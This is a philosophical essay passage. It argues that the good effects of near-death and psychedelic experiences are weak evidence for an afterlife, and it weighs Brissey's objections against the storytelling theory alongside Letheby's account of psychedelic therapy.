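False beliefs can also have good effects. A man who wrongly thinks he has a year to live may make peace with his brother. People with incompatible religions become kinder and calmer after their experiences, though their doctrines can't all be true. So good effects are only weak evidence for what an experience seemed to reveal, even though they are an excellent reason to value it.

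Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin have tried to explain how NDEs could transform people without being accurate. As Brissey summarizes their account, an NDE works like a powerful story in which a loving guide leads the person from the familiar into the unknown, much as parents and teachers guide a child. The story reminds people of those who cared for them and makes them want to live up to that example. They argue that fiction or a visit to the Grand Canyon can also change people.

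Brissey objects that people who have had NDEs don't regard them as stories. In one online survey, 962 of 1,006 respondents called their experience "definitely real". In van Lommel's Dutch study, most patients with NDEs strongly believed in an afterlife, and the positive changes in their lives were clearer after eight years than after two. Brissey thinks the obvious explanation is that they changed because they expected an afterlife. He knows of nobody who was transformed by an NDE they considered a valuable fiction symbolizing life's journey, and he doubts that seeing the Grand Canyon often has such lasting effects.

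These are strong objections to the storytelling theory, but they aren't evidence for an afterlife. Physicalists can accept Brissey's explanation that people change because they believe their NDE was real, since the belief would have the same effect if it were false. In the survey by Sweeney and colleagues, fear of death fell about as often after drug experiences as after non-drug ones.

Brissey also argues that physicalists can't account for objective morality or free will, and so can't explain why people become more moral after an NDE. But why someone becomes kinder is a psychological question that both physicalists and dualists can study without first settling whether moral truths are objective.

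The philosopher Chris Letheby makes a better case that the benefits can be real even if physicalism is true, though he writes about psychedelics, not NDEs. In his 2021 book *Philosophy of Psychedelics*, he responds to the worry that psychedelic therapy comforts people by giving them a delusion. He argues that it works mainly by loosening rigid ways of thinking about oneself, which doesn't require believing in a cosmic mind. He also thinks people can learn true things from the experience. For example, someone who has felt their usual sense of self dissolve has learned at first hand that it can change, which is true whether or not consciousness is physical.

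This view has some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in drug studies often attach great spiritual importance to their experience even if they still believe that nothing exists beyond nature. They are close to what Brissey said he couldn't find, although a drug caused their experiences.

It is unclear whether people whose beliefs stay the same after such an experience benefit as much as people whose beliefs change. Timmermann's team found that larger shifts away from physicalism were associated with greater improvements in mental health. The new beliefs may have helped, or a stronger experience may have caused both changes. Researchers could learn more by following people who gain a non-physicalist belief and later give it up. If those people stayed well, the belief was probably not what had helped them.
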